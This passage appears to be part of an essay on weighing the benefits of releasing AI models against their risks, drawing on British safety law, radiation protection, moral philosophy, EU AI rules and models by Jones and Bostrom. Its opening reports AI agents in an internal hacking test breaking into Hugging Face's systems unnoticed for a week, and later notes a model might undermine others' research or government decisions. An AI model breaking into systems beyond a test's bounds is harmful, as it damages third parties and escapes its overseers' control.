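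An incident at OpenAI in July showed that AI models can cause harm before they are released. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model played a key role and that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. OpenAI deactivated that model and paused the training of new ones for two weeks. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which were stronger than those in the test, would have prevented the attack.

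Releasing a model still adds risks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also had to consider that the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. An internal model may therefore be safer than the same model on sale, but it can still cause harm, and it brings the public little direct benefit.

The invented example gave "no release" a net benefit of zero, which is right only if the developer doesn't use the model either. Suppose internal use causes the public 5 units of expected harm, whatever the developer releases. Keeping the model internal is then worth −5 to the public, and the mixed release that vets both cyber and biology users is worth 70 instead of 75. The ranking of the options stays the same, but the developer now needs to justify using the model even if it never releases the model.

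## Harms that benefits may not offset

In nearly every version of the invented example so far, a large enough benefit could make up for any harm. For the gravest harms, safety regulators often use a *veto* instead, which is a rule that rejects an option because of one harm, whatever its benefits.

Suppose the developer in the example caps biological harm at 5 units. The best mixed release, which leaves biology open, causes 20 units of biological harm and fails. The version that also vets biology users causes only 2 and passes. It is worth 75 units instead of 77, a small loss for keeping a dangerous ability from unvetted users. The decision is harder when a cap reduces a release's value by much more, and some well-known safety limits are not vetoes.

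### Tolerable risk in Britain

In 1986, after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station called Sizewell B, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extends the idea to other industries. It sorts risks into three regions:

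| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | No, except for "exceptional reasons" |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Yes, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Yes, and HSE usually asks for no further action |

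HSE has a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the industrial sites on Canvey Island, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

The limits on individual risk rule out very few activities. In 1999–2000, workers in farming, forestry and related industries had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 13,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite", partly because public concern often decides first whether a risk is acceptable. For example, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Deaths from such activities were rare, but the public wanted stricter control, and companies that run them for young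 people have needed a licence since 1996.

In practice, more depends on the duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An English court explained what this means in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of HSE's draft advice, turns this into a formula. A company can leave out a precaution if:

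cost of the precaution ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

In the invented example, vetting biology users gives up 20 units of research benefit to prevent 18 units of harm, a ratio of 1.11. An ordinary cost-benefit sum would reject vetting, but a factor of 2 would require it. The developer would therefore arrive at the 75-unit release without a cap. Withdrawing the biology ability would give up another 10 units of benefit to prevent the last 2 units of harm, a ratio of 5. The developer could stop at vetting if the factor were 2, but would have to withdraw the ability if it were 10. This treats lost research as a cost of the precaution, which seems fair, since HSE counts lost convenience and choice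 as costs when it considers banning a product.

These switching points, 1.11 and 5, match those found earlier by varying the weight on biological harm, because the disproportion factor is such a weight. ALARP therefore counts benefits but gives harm more weight, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh the harm.

### Radiation

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations form the basis of radiation law in most countries, combines weighing with a veto. A new source of radiation has to pass three tests:

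- *Justification:* under ICRP's wording, any decision that changes people's exposure "should do more good than harm". The dispute over the MOX plant was about this test.
- *Optimisation:* the operator must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
- *Dose limits:* no individual's total dose from planned sources may exceed a fixed limit, which is 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. For workers it is 20 a year, averaged over five years.

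In radiation protection, benefits count towards justification and the cost of precautions counts in optimisation, but neither can justify a dose above the limit. Suppose a plant supplies cheap electricity to a million people but exposes one family living beside it to 3 millisieverts a year, which is above the limit. The plant may well do more good than harm overall, but the operator must still reduce the family's dose, by adding shielding or in some other way. Without the limit, a plant could expose a few neighbours to any dose, provided enough other people benefited.

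ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) exempts patients from dose limits because such limits would often do more harm than good. Radiotherapy, for example, works only at doses far above the public limit. The exemption makes sense because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, so it would be a poor model for an AI release that puts other people at risk.

### Vetoes between options

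ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, uses a weaker kind of veto. It compares options two at a time and treats the weights on the criteria as votes. One option *outranks* another if it is at least as good on criteria that hold a large enough share of the votes and not too much worse on any one criterion. The gap that counts as too much is the *veto threshold*.

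The two mixed releases, one with open biology and the other with vetted biology, are the same on cyber defence, cyber harm and general work. The open version is better on medical research, and the vetted version is better on biological harm. Under the earlier weights, which total 185 votes, the open version is at least as good as the vetted one on criteria worth 165 votes (89%), and the vetted version is at least as good as the open one on criteria worth 155 (84%). If an option needs 75% of the votes to outrank another, each release outranks the other and the method can't separate them.

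If the developer adds a veto threshold of 15 units on biological harm, the open version no longer outranks the vetted one, because it is 18 units worse on that harm. The vetted version still outranks the open one. Extra medical benefit, however large, can't reverse this unless the developer also sets a veto threshold for medical research.

Because this veto depends on the gap between two options, it offers little protection when both are terrible. It would not rule out a release causing 510 units of biological harm if the alternative caused 500. The developer can largely fix this by including "no release", which causes no biological harm, among the options.

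### When a cap is expensive

The loss from a cap is the best net benefit available without it minus the best available with it. Suppose open access to biology would bring 90 units of medical benefit instead of 30, because most of the useful research happens in places the vetting scheme can't reach. Vetted access still brings 10. The mixed release with open biology now has a net benefit of 137 units and the one with vetted biology still has 75, so the cap reduces net benefit by 62 units.

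Before changing the cap, the developer should look for options between these two. The cap allows 5 units of harm, and vetted access causes only 2. If admitting every registered laboratory, for example, brought 60 units of benefit and 5 of harm, the release would be worth 122, and the cap would reduce the value of the best available option by only 15. A large loss may just mean that nobody has designed a good option within the limit.

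If no such option exists, the developer can calculate how much extra weight biological harm would need to outweigh the benefit lost to the cap. Open access would add 80 units of benefit and 18 of harm, so the harm would need at least 80 ÷ 18, or about 4.4, times the weight the developer gave it. Someone who suspects that the estimate of harm is ten times too low can reasonably keep the cap, but someone who trusts the estimate needs another reason, such as a belief that nobody may impose this kind of risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

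The 62 units also represent people who stay ill because researchers didn't have the model. HSE recognises this problem and warns that strict limits can make decision-makers plan for unrealistic worst cases and pay disproportionate costs. But it objects to pure cost-benefit analysis, which sets no upper bound on risk. Its allowance for exceptional reasons is a sensible compromise if someone other than the developer decides what counts as exceptional.

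A cap doesn't constrain a developer that raises it whenever it blocks a valuable release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that setting limits in advance prevents companies from persuading themselves afterwards that a risk is acceptable. They also warn that limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates. With a cap of 5, a developer could gain dozens of units by lowering an estimate from 5.1 to 4.9. The more a developer would gain by exceeding the cap, the more important it is that outsiders check the estimate.

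The range of harms the cap covers matters as much as its level. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators used to set three separate limits for rocket launches, of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A developer that divided biological harm into four categories and capped each at 5 units would allow 20 units in total, the amount of harm the original cap was meant to prevent.

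### Many small benefits against one grave harm

A cap can also rest on the view that some benefits are too small to outweigh a grave harm, however many people receive them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrates this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room under equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits, but the pain will continue.

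Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a billion. He holds that a decision is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle behind it, and he compares people's objections one at a time. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's objection to an hour of electric shocks, and the viewers can't combine theirs. PRAISE similarly asks whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a decision.

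Scanlon does let numbers matter when the harms are similar, as when someone can save either one life or two. He also considers whether a somewhat lesser harm, such as blindness, might count against death if it affects enough people. In the earlier variant of the AI release where the cyber and medical benefits overlap, they total 65 units, so full release outweighs the 70 units of harm only with the 25 units from general work. If much of that harm consists of deaths, Scanlon's argument suggests that easier bookkeeping is the wrong kind of benefit to make up the difference.

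Alastair Norcross had defended the opposite view a year earlier, in *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (1997). He argues that preventing enough mild headaches can be better than saving a life. One death seems less bad than some larger number of slightly less serious injuries, which seem less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. If each comparison is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step is wrong, and every step looks reasonable.

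Norcross adds that people already accept such trades. A much lower speed limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be that drivers arrive later, but most people don't think governments are obliged to impose one.

Speed limits differ from the transmitter room because Jones already knows that he will suffer, whereas a driver accepts a small risk in return for faster journeys. Johann Frick builds on this difference in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one kind. The first vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leave them unharmed.

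About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine and none with the first. Anyone comparing final outcomes person by person would have to choose the first, because death is worse than a limp. Frick would choose the second because he judges the choice by each child's prospects beforehand, and a small risk of death may be better for every child than certain paralysis. But if doctors already knew which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to save, those children would have a decisive objection to using it.

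Frick's approach explains why people can accept road traffic without accepting that the station should leave Jones where he is. It also makes some releases easier to justify than others. If nobody can predict who would die in a biological attack, and the research improves everyone's chances of a long life, each person may have reason to accept the risk. But the small hospitals in the earlier variation can expect from the start to lose 25 units, so they could object even though the release has a net benefit of 45.

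This approach can reward ignorance, because the less a developer knows about who would suffer, the easier it is to claim that everyone faces the same small risk. A developer that relies on it should therefore have to look for groups that could expect more harm than benefit.

### Automated vehicles and shifted risk

Regulators of automated vehicles face a similar choice between judging total harm and judging harm to individuals. In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that regulators should license such vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks", and safety engineers now call it a *positive risk balance*. Avoided harm is the only benefit that counts in this test, so cheaper or more comfortable travel can't make up for extra casualties.

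Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a good total can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. These invented figures for deaths per billion miles show how:

| | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---:|---:|
| People in vehicles | 10 | 4 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The automated vehicles save five lives overall, so they have a positive risk balance, but they kill 50% more pedestrians than human drivers do. The gain comes from safer rides, which the pedestrians don't get. Under Frick's approach, people who walk everywhere could object in advance, because they can tell that their own prospects would get worse.

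The extra risk to pedestrians does not necessarily mean that regulators should ban the vehicles, since a ban would lead to five more deaths overall for every billion miles. Regulators could first require the company to reduce that risk, for instance by making its vehicles drive more slowly near crossings. British safety law has a milder rule. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, if a precaution moves risk to other people, their added risk counts against its benefits. A chemical company that replaces a large tank with drums may protect its neighbours, but it must also consider the risk to the workers who change the drums. This rule ensures that somebody notices the shift, but it still allows a large gain for one group to outweigh a smaller loss for another.

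Koopman also points out that nobody excuses a human driver with a good record for running a red light, and he thinks a company's computer driver should owe other road users the same care. This objection applies even if every group is safer on average.

Checking the risk to each group takes much more evidence than checking the total risk. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Pedestrians make up less than a fifth of deaths on American roads, so showing the same for pedestrians alone would take more than five times the distance. Regulators may have to rely on data from less serious collisions and near misses instead.

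### What current AI rules allow

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

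Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the model's "systemic" risks, those that could spread widely, to be acceptable. The company must define measurable levels of capability for at least four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It must judge the overall risk as well as each kind, and add a safety margin for problems such as users getting around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model until the risk is acceptable.

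This test for accepting risk doesn't mention benefits, though in the introduction the signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. A company that has found a risk unacceptable therefore can't cite benefits to justify proceeding. But the company writes its own criteria, and the code doesn't forbid it from considering benefits when deciding how strict to make them. If the developer in the invented example expected 90 units of medical benefit from open biology, it could set its cap at 25 units instead of 5. It would have to justify the cap to the AI Office but could leave out the expected benefit.

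Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, makes a broader version of this criticism. Companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. The classification would be even more useful if companies had to state which benefits influenced their limits. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that evaluations of biological risk have concentrated on ordinary public release and given less consistent attention to programmes for trusted users. This gap is serious if a company relies on vetted access to bring a model under the cap.

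Koessler and colleagues propose limits on risk itself rather than on capability. These *risk thresholds* would cap the likelihood of a harm of a given size, and greater benefits would justify a less strict threshold. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend that thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies use them mainly to choose capability limits. They also accept that a company might keep a capability limit that appears to allow too much risk, because those capabilities are very beneficial. Benefits could then count both in setting the threshold and in excusing a breach of it. A company that uses benefits in both ways should at least show that it hasn't counted the same one twice.

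Other industries offer little help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case falls within that range, but so would a limit a thousand times stricter. Shipping regulators have tried to derive a limit from benefits. They used airline revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never becomes revenue for the company whose model helped make it.

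Developers have been slow to set numerical limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company promised to keep risks "acceptable" without defining the word. The assessment recommended that the company state the largest risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. Anthropic has since moved from a fixed limit to a comparison of benefits and risks. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026), but it lets them choose the level and therefore decide whether benefits affect it.

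A few rules exclude benefits more firmly. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and a company can't defend a banned use by showing that it does more good than harm. But lawmakers sometimes weighed benefits when they wrote the bans. For example, the Act generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places but allows it for some purposes, such as searching for missing people.

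*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of absolute limits to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, wants governments to agree on similar bans for AI. The treaties ban physical objects, but a red line for AI may depend on a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help in making a biological weapon. That phrase has no agreed numerical threshold, so a developer and its critics could accept the same red line and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

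## Uncertain benefits against a chance of catastrophe

A model can stay under a cap on catastrophic risk and still have some chance of causing a catastrophe, while its benefits may never occur. Every figure in the invented example is an average over possible outcomes. The 60 units of cyber benefit could be a certain gain of 60, or an even chance of 120 or nothing. The 20 units of biological harm could be a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster of size 20,000. The release decision can reasonably depend on these details even though the net benefit is the same.

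### One true benefit or five true safety claims

If any one of a model's claimed benefits would be enough to justify release, the developer needs only one of those claims to be true. But the safety claims in a safety case usually all have to be true, because a model that can't help make a weapon may still be able to shut down a power grid.

Suppose a developer claims five benefits, none of them real, and tests each with a 5% chance of a false success. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and it rises with each benefit added to the list. Now suppose a safety case depends on five independent claims all being true, and each is 95% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and it falls with each uncertain claim added to the argument.

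Both results depend on whether the errors tend to occur together:

| How the five errors are related | At least one false benefit passes | All five safety claims are true |
|---|---:|---:|
| They always occur together | 5% | 95% |
| They are independent | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| They never occur together | 25% | 75% |

Shared errors therefore improve both figures, but they weaken safeguards that back each other up. If two safeguards each fail in 10% of attacks, both fail in 1% of attacks when the failures are independent and in 10% when the same trick defeats both. In the invented example, which is a cumulative case, full release needs the cyber benefit and at least one of the other two benefits. If each benefit is 90% likely to be real, independently of the others, the chance of meeting that condition is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%.

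Drug regulators have rules for both kinds of claim. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring. Either effect would be enough, so the company has two chances to succeed by luck and must use a stricter test. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Requiring both effects makes a lucky success less likely, but it also makes a good drug more likely to fail. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect and the two are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. The FDA recommends larger trials to make up for this and does not let companies relax the tests.

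The simplest correction for several chances of success, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. With two tests and a 5% limit, each result must meet 2.5%. The Holm method applies 2.5% to the stronger result and, if that passes, 5% to the weaker one. The Hochberg method starts with the weaker result and accepts both if it meets 5%. Otherwise the stronger one must meet 2.5%. The percentages in the first column below are the chances of getting results at least as extreme if the drug did nothing:

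| Two results | Bonferroni | Holm | Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 4% | Accepts the first | Accepts both | Accepts both |
| 3% and 4% | Accepts neither | Accepts neither | Accepts both |

The Hochberg method accepts the most, but it can let through too many false results when the errors tend to go in opposite directions.

A developer testing five benefits could limit the chance of a false success to 1% for each, which would keep the overall chance of a false success just under 5%. To be 95% confident in a safety case with five independent claims, the developer would need to be about 99% confident in each. The first calculation uses the error rates of tests, while the second uses the probability that claims are true. A benefit that passes a test with a 5% error rate isn't necessarily 95% likely to be real, because that also depends on how plausible the benefit was before the test.

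### How well promoters forecast benefits

Statistical corrections protect against luck but not against optimistic forecasts. There is no long record of AI developers' forecasts to check, but there is one for public works. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 projects built between 1927 and 2013 in 104 countries, according to ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*. The projects included dams, railways, roads and power plants.

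Forecasters overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, according to a summary by Oxford's Saïd Business School. Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* reports that the average road cost 24% more than forecast and brought 96% of the forecast benefit, which implies a smaller overestimate of about 29%. On average, forecasters did not overestimate costs or underestimate benefits for any of the eight types of project. Random errors should go in both directions about equally often, so Flyvbjerg and Bester blame bias.

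It is less clear that the projects were bad investments. For transport, these data measure benefits by the number of vehicles or passengers in the first year, and costs include only construction. A metro line may gain passengers for decades. A project with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 4 would also return twice its cost if the true ratio were half the forecast. Some of the apparent bias may come from selection. If planners make honest but imprecise forecasts for 20 projects and build the five that look best, they will tend to pick projects whose benefits they have overestimated.

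Public works are an imperfect guide to AI, whose users may find benefits that nobody predicted. The figures still provide a useful test of the invented example, where a ratio below 1 means that a release does more harm than good:

| Release | Forecast benefit ÷ harm | If the forecast is 50% too high | If it is 200% too high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 1.64 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Mixed (only cyber vetted) | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
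| Vetted users only | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Both restricted releases still pass with even the largest error, but full release fails once the forecast ratio is about 64% too high. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend independent audits, and rewards and penalties for forecasters. A developer could apply the same idea by tying its managers' bonuses to benefits that auditors later confirm.

### An even chance of no cyber benefit

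Suppose the cyber benefit of full release is equally likely to be 120 or 0, perhaps because nobody knows whether defenders will install the repairs. The average is still 60. If vetted users get five sixths of whatever the benefit turns out to be, as before, the net benefits are:

| Option | Cyber benefit is real | No cyber benefit | Expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full release | 105 | −15 | 45 |
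| Vetted users only | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Mixed (only cyber vetted) | 127 | 27 | 77 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release has the same expected net benefit as before, but it has a 50% chance of doing net harm. The mixed release is best whether or not the cyber benefit is real, so the developer can choose it without deciding how much risk to take.

If the developer can't split the release and must choose between full release and none, the decision depends on its attitude to risk. Full release has the higher expected value, 45 against 0. A *risk-averse* developer gives losses extra weight. If it counts each unit lost as *k* units gained, it should release only if 105 exceeds 15*k*, that is, if *k* is below 7. Under a worst-case rule, which decision theorists call *maximin*, the developer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would therefore reject full release, because −15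 is worse than 0.

The usual defence of expected value fails for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make later decisions, because it relies on gains and losses evening out over many decisions. For example, a developer that made a hundred independent releases like this one would almost certainly do more good than harm.

Suppose again that the cyber benefit of 60 is certain, but that the 20 units of biological harm are a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 20,000. Full release then gains 65 units in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 19,935 in the other. The average is still 45, but the developer should refuse once k exceeds about 3.3. Someone who thinks a loss of 20,000 is more than 20,000 times as bad as a loss of 1 should refuse at an even lower k.

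Maximin avoids such gambles but ignores how likely the disaster is. In this example, vetting biology users cuts the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the worst outcome is just as bad, so vetting makes no difference under this rule. Withholding the model can also have a terrible worst case, such as a pandemic that medical research could have stopped. John Rawls defended maximin only for cases where people can't rely on the probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The risk of a biological weapon may meet the first and third conditions, but sick people do care about new treatments. A cap on catastrophic risk is more useful than maximin here because it takes account of probability.

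### Waiting for better information

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty gives people a reason to postpone an irreversible decision, even if they aren't averse to risk. A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still build a dam there next year, but once it builds the dam, it can't restore the valley if people later come to value it more. The extra value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives is called *option value*.

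In the earlier example, the benefit has an even chance of being 120 or 0. If a year of trials would reveal which, a developer that waits can release the model only if the benefit is real. Waiting then offers an even chance of gaining 105 or nothing, worth 52.5 on average, compared with 45 for releasing now. The option value of waiting is therefore 7.5 units, because there is an even chance of avoiding a 15-unit loss. If delaying repairs and research by a year would lose more than 7.5 units, the developer should release now.

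Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. Laboratory tests may never show whether hospitals install repairs, but giving the model to a few hundred hospitals could. A restricted release can therefore provide both information and benefits while the developer can still withdraw the model, which would not be possible after publishing its weights.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient who dies before a treatment arrives can't benefit from it. How much harm delay causes and how much risk it removes are central questions in the debate over AI that might either greatly lengthen human life or end it.

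### Jones on growth and longer life

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for what AI might bring. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by a rate *g* of 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction risk of *δ*. Society should keep using it as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If δ is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, it should stop when v reaches 5, and since v is already about 6, it should never start.

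How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Jones uses a standard formula for the value people get from consuming *c*:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The constant ū makes life better than death, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term. With a yearly risk of 1%, the best choices are:

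| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. The difference between them can change the answer from 40 years to none, so the model is more useful for understanding why people disagree than for deciding what to do.

In his second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI, which may bring longer life as well as faster growth. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below a cutoff:

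δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions reduce welfare per person, in years of today's consumption, to:

W = 7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

Here *m* is the yearly death rate, and 0.01 is the rate at which society discounts the future, after an allowance for births. The first term is what life would be worth with unlimited consumption. The second is what people lose because their consumption is limited. Without AI, Jones assumes 2% growth and a 1% death rate, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI might raise growth to 10% and halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy:

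| What AI brings | Death rate | Growth | Welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (no AI) | 1% | 2% | 325.0 | |
| Faster growth | 1% | 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Longer life | 0.5% | 2% | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Both | 0.5% | 10% | 458.0 | 29.0% |

Jones gives the cutoffs for faster growth and for both benefits together, and the cutoff for longer life alone follows from his formula. Adding longer life to faster growth multiplies the acceptable risk by six. Infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because it can only remove the second term. Longer life has no such limit, and Jones describes it as "in the same units" as extinction risk.

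Under the removal test, at an extinction risk of 20%, longer life is a sufficient benefit and faster growth is dispensable. If the claim about longer life is false, the case fails, however well the developer has proved the claim about growth. For anyone who uses the 29% figure, the most important evidence is therefore evidence that AI would double life expectancy. Jones assumes this doubling and doesn't try to show it.

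In the model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends life. When AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't extend life, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. One reason is that the birth rate stays fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones replies that a model with a fixed number of births each year, no discounting and doubled lifespans would still justify a risk of up to 50%. That is a very large risk, but the drop from 91% shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions about population.

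Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think the risk of extinction is worse. His model leaves out waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he found that a pause was best in some cases.

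### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), even at a high risk. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day.

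His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. An immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

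People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which they should stop waiting:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, launching maximises life expectancy once the risk falls to 18.6%. That threshold is 3.4% if research halves the risk each year, and 69% if research cuts it by only 1% a year, because waiting then achieves so little. The model's risk threshold for launching is therefore highest when safety research is going badly, which few people would want as a policy.

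Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best waiting times are:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
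| People are moderately averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The short waits depend heavily on the death rate of 2.5%. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by the 40 years people have left, as if people of all ages were equally likely to die. But at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Putting that rate into the formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the wait in the top row of the table then grows from eight months to roughly a decade. Most people alive today will still die without a great medical advance, but far fewer of them will die during a short delay than the model implies.

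Bostrom's more detailed models favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. Researchers could learn more during the pause because they could test the finished system. He also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe would fail four tests out of five on average, but a few tests could hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. Launching early after good results and late after bad ones is better than fixing a date in advance. As with Arrow and Fisher's option value, testing helps only if the people in charge would change their plans in response to the results.

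He warns that an official pause could push development into less careful countries or secret military programmes. Computing power might also build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in abilities afterwards, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Future people, consent and slower development

Bostrom's models count only people alive now. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view that only living people count as a complete ethics, but thinks it worth working out what each part of a complex ethics implies. He added that voters and governments care much more about current citizens than about people who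 might exist in the distant future.

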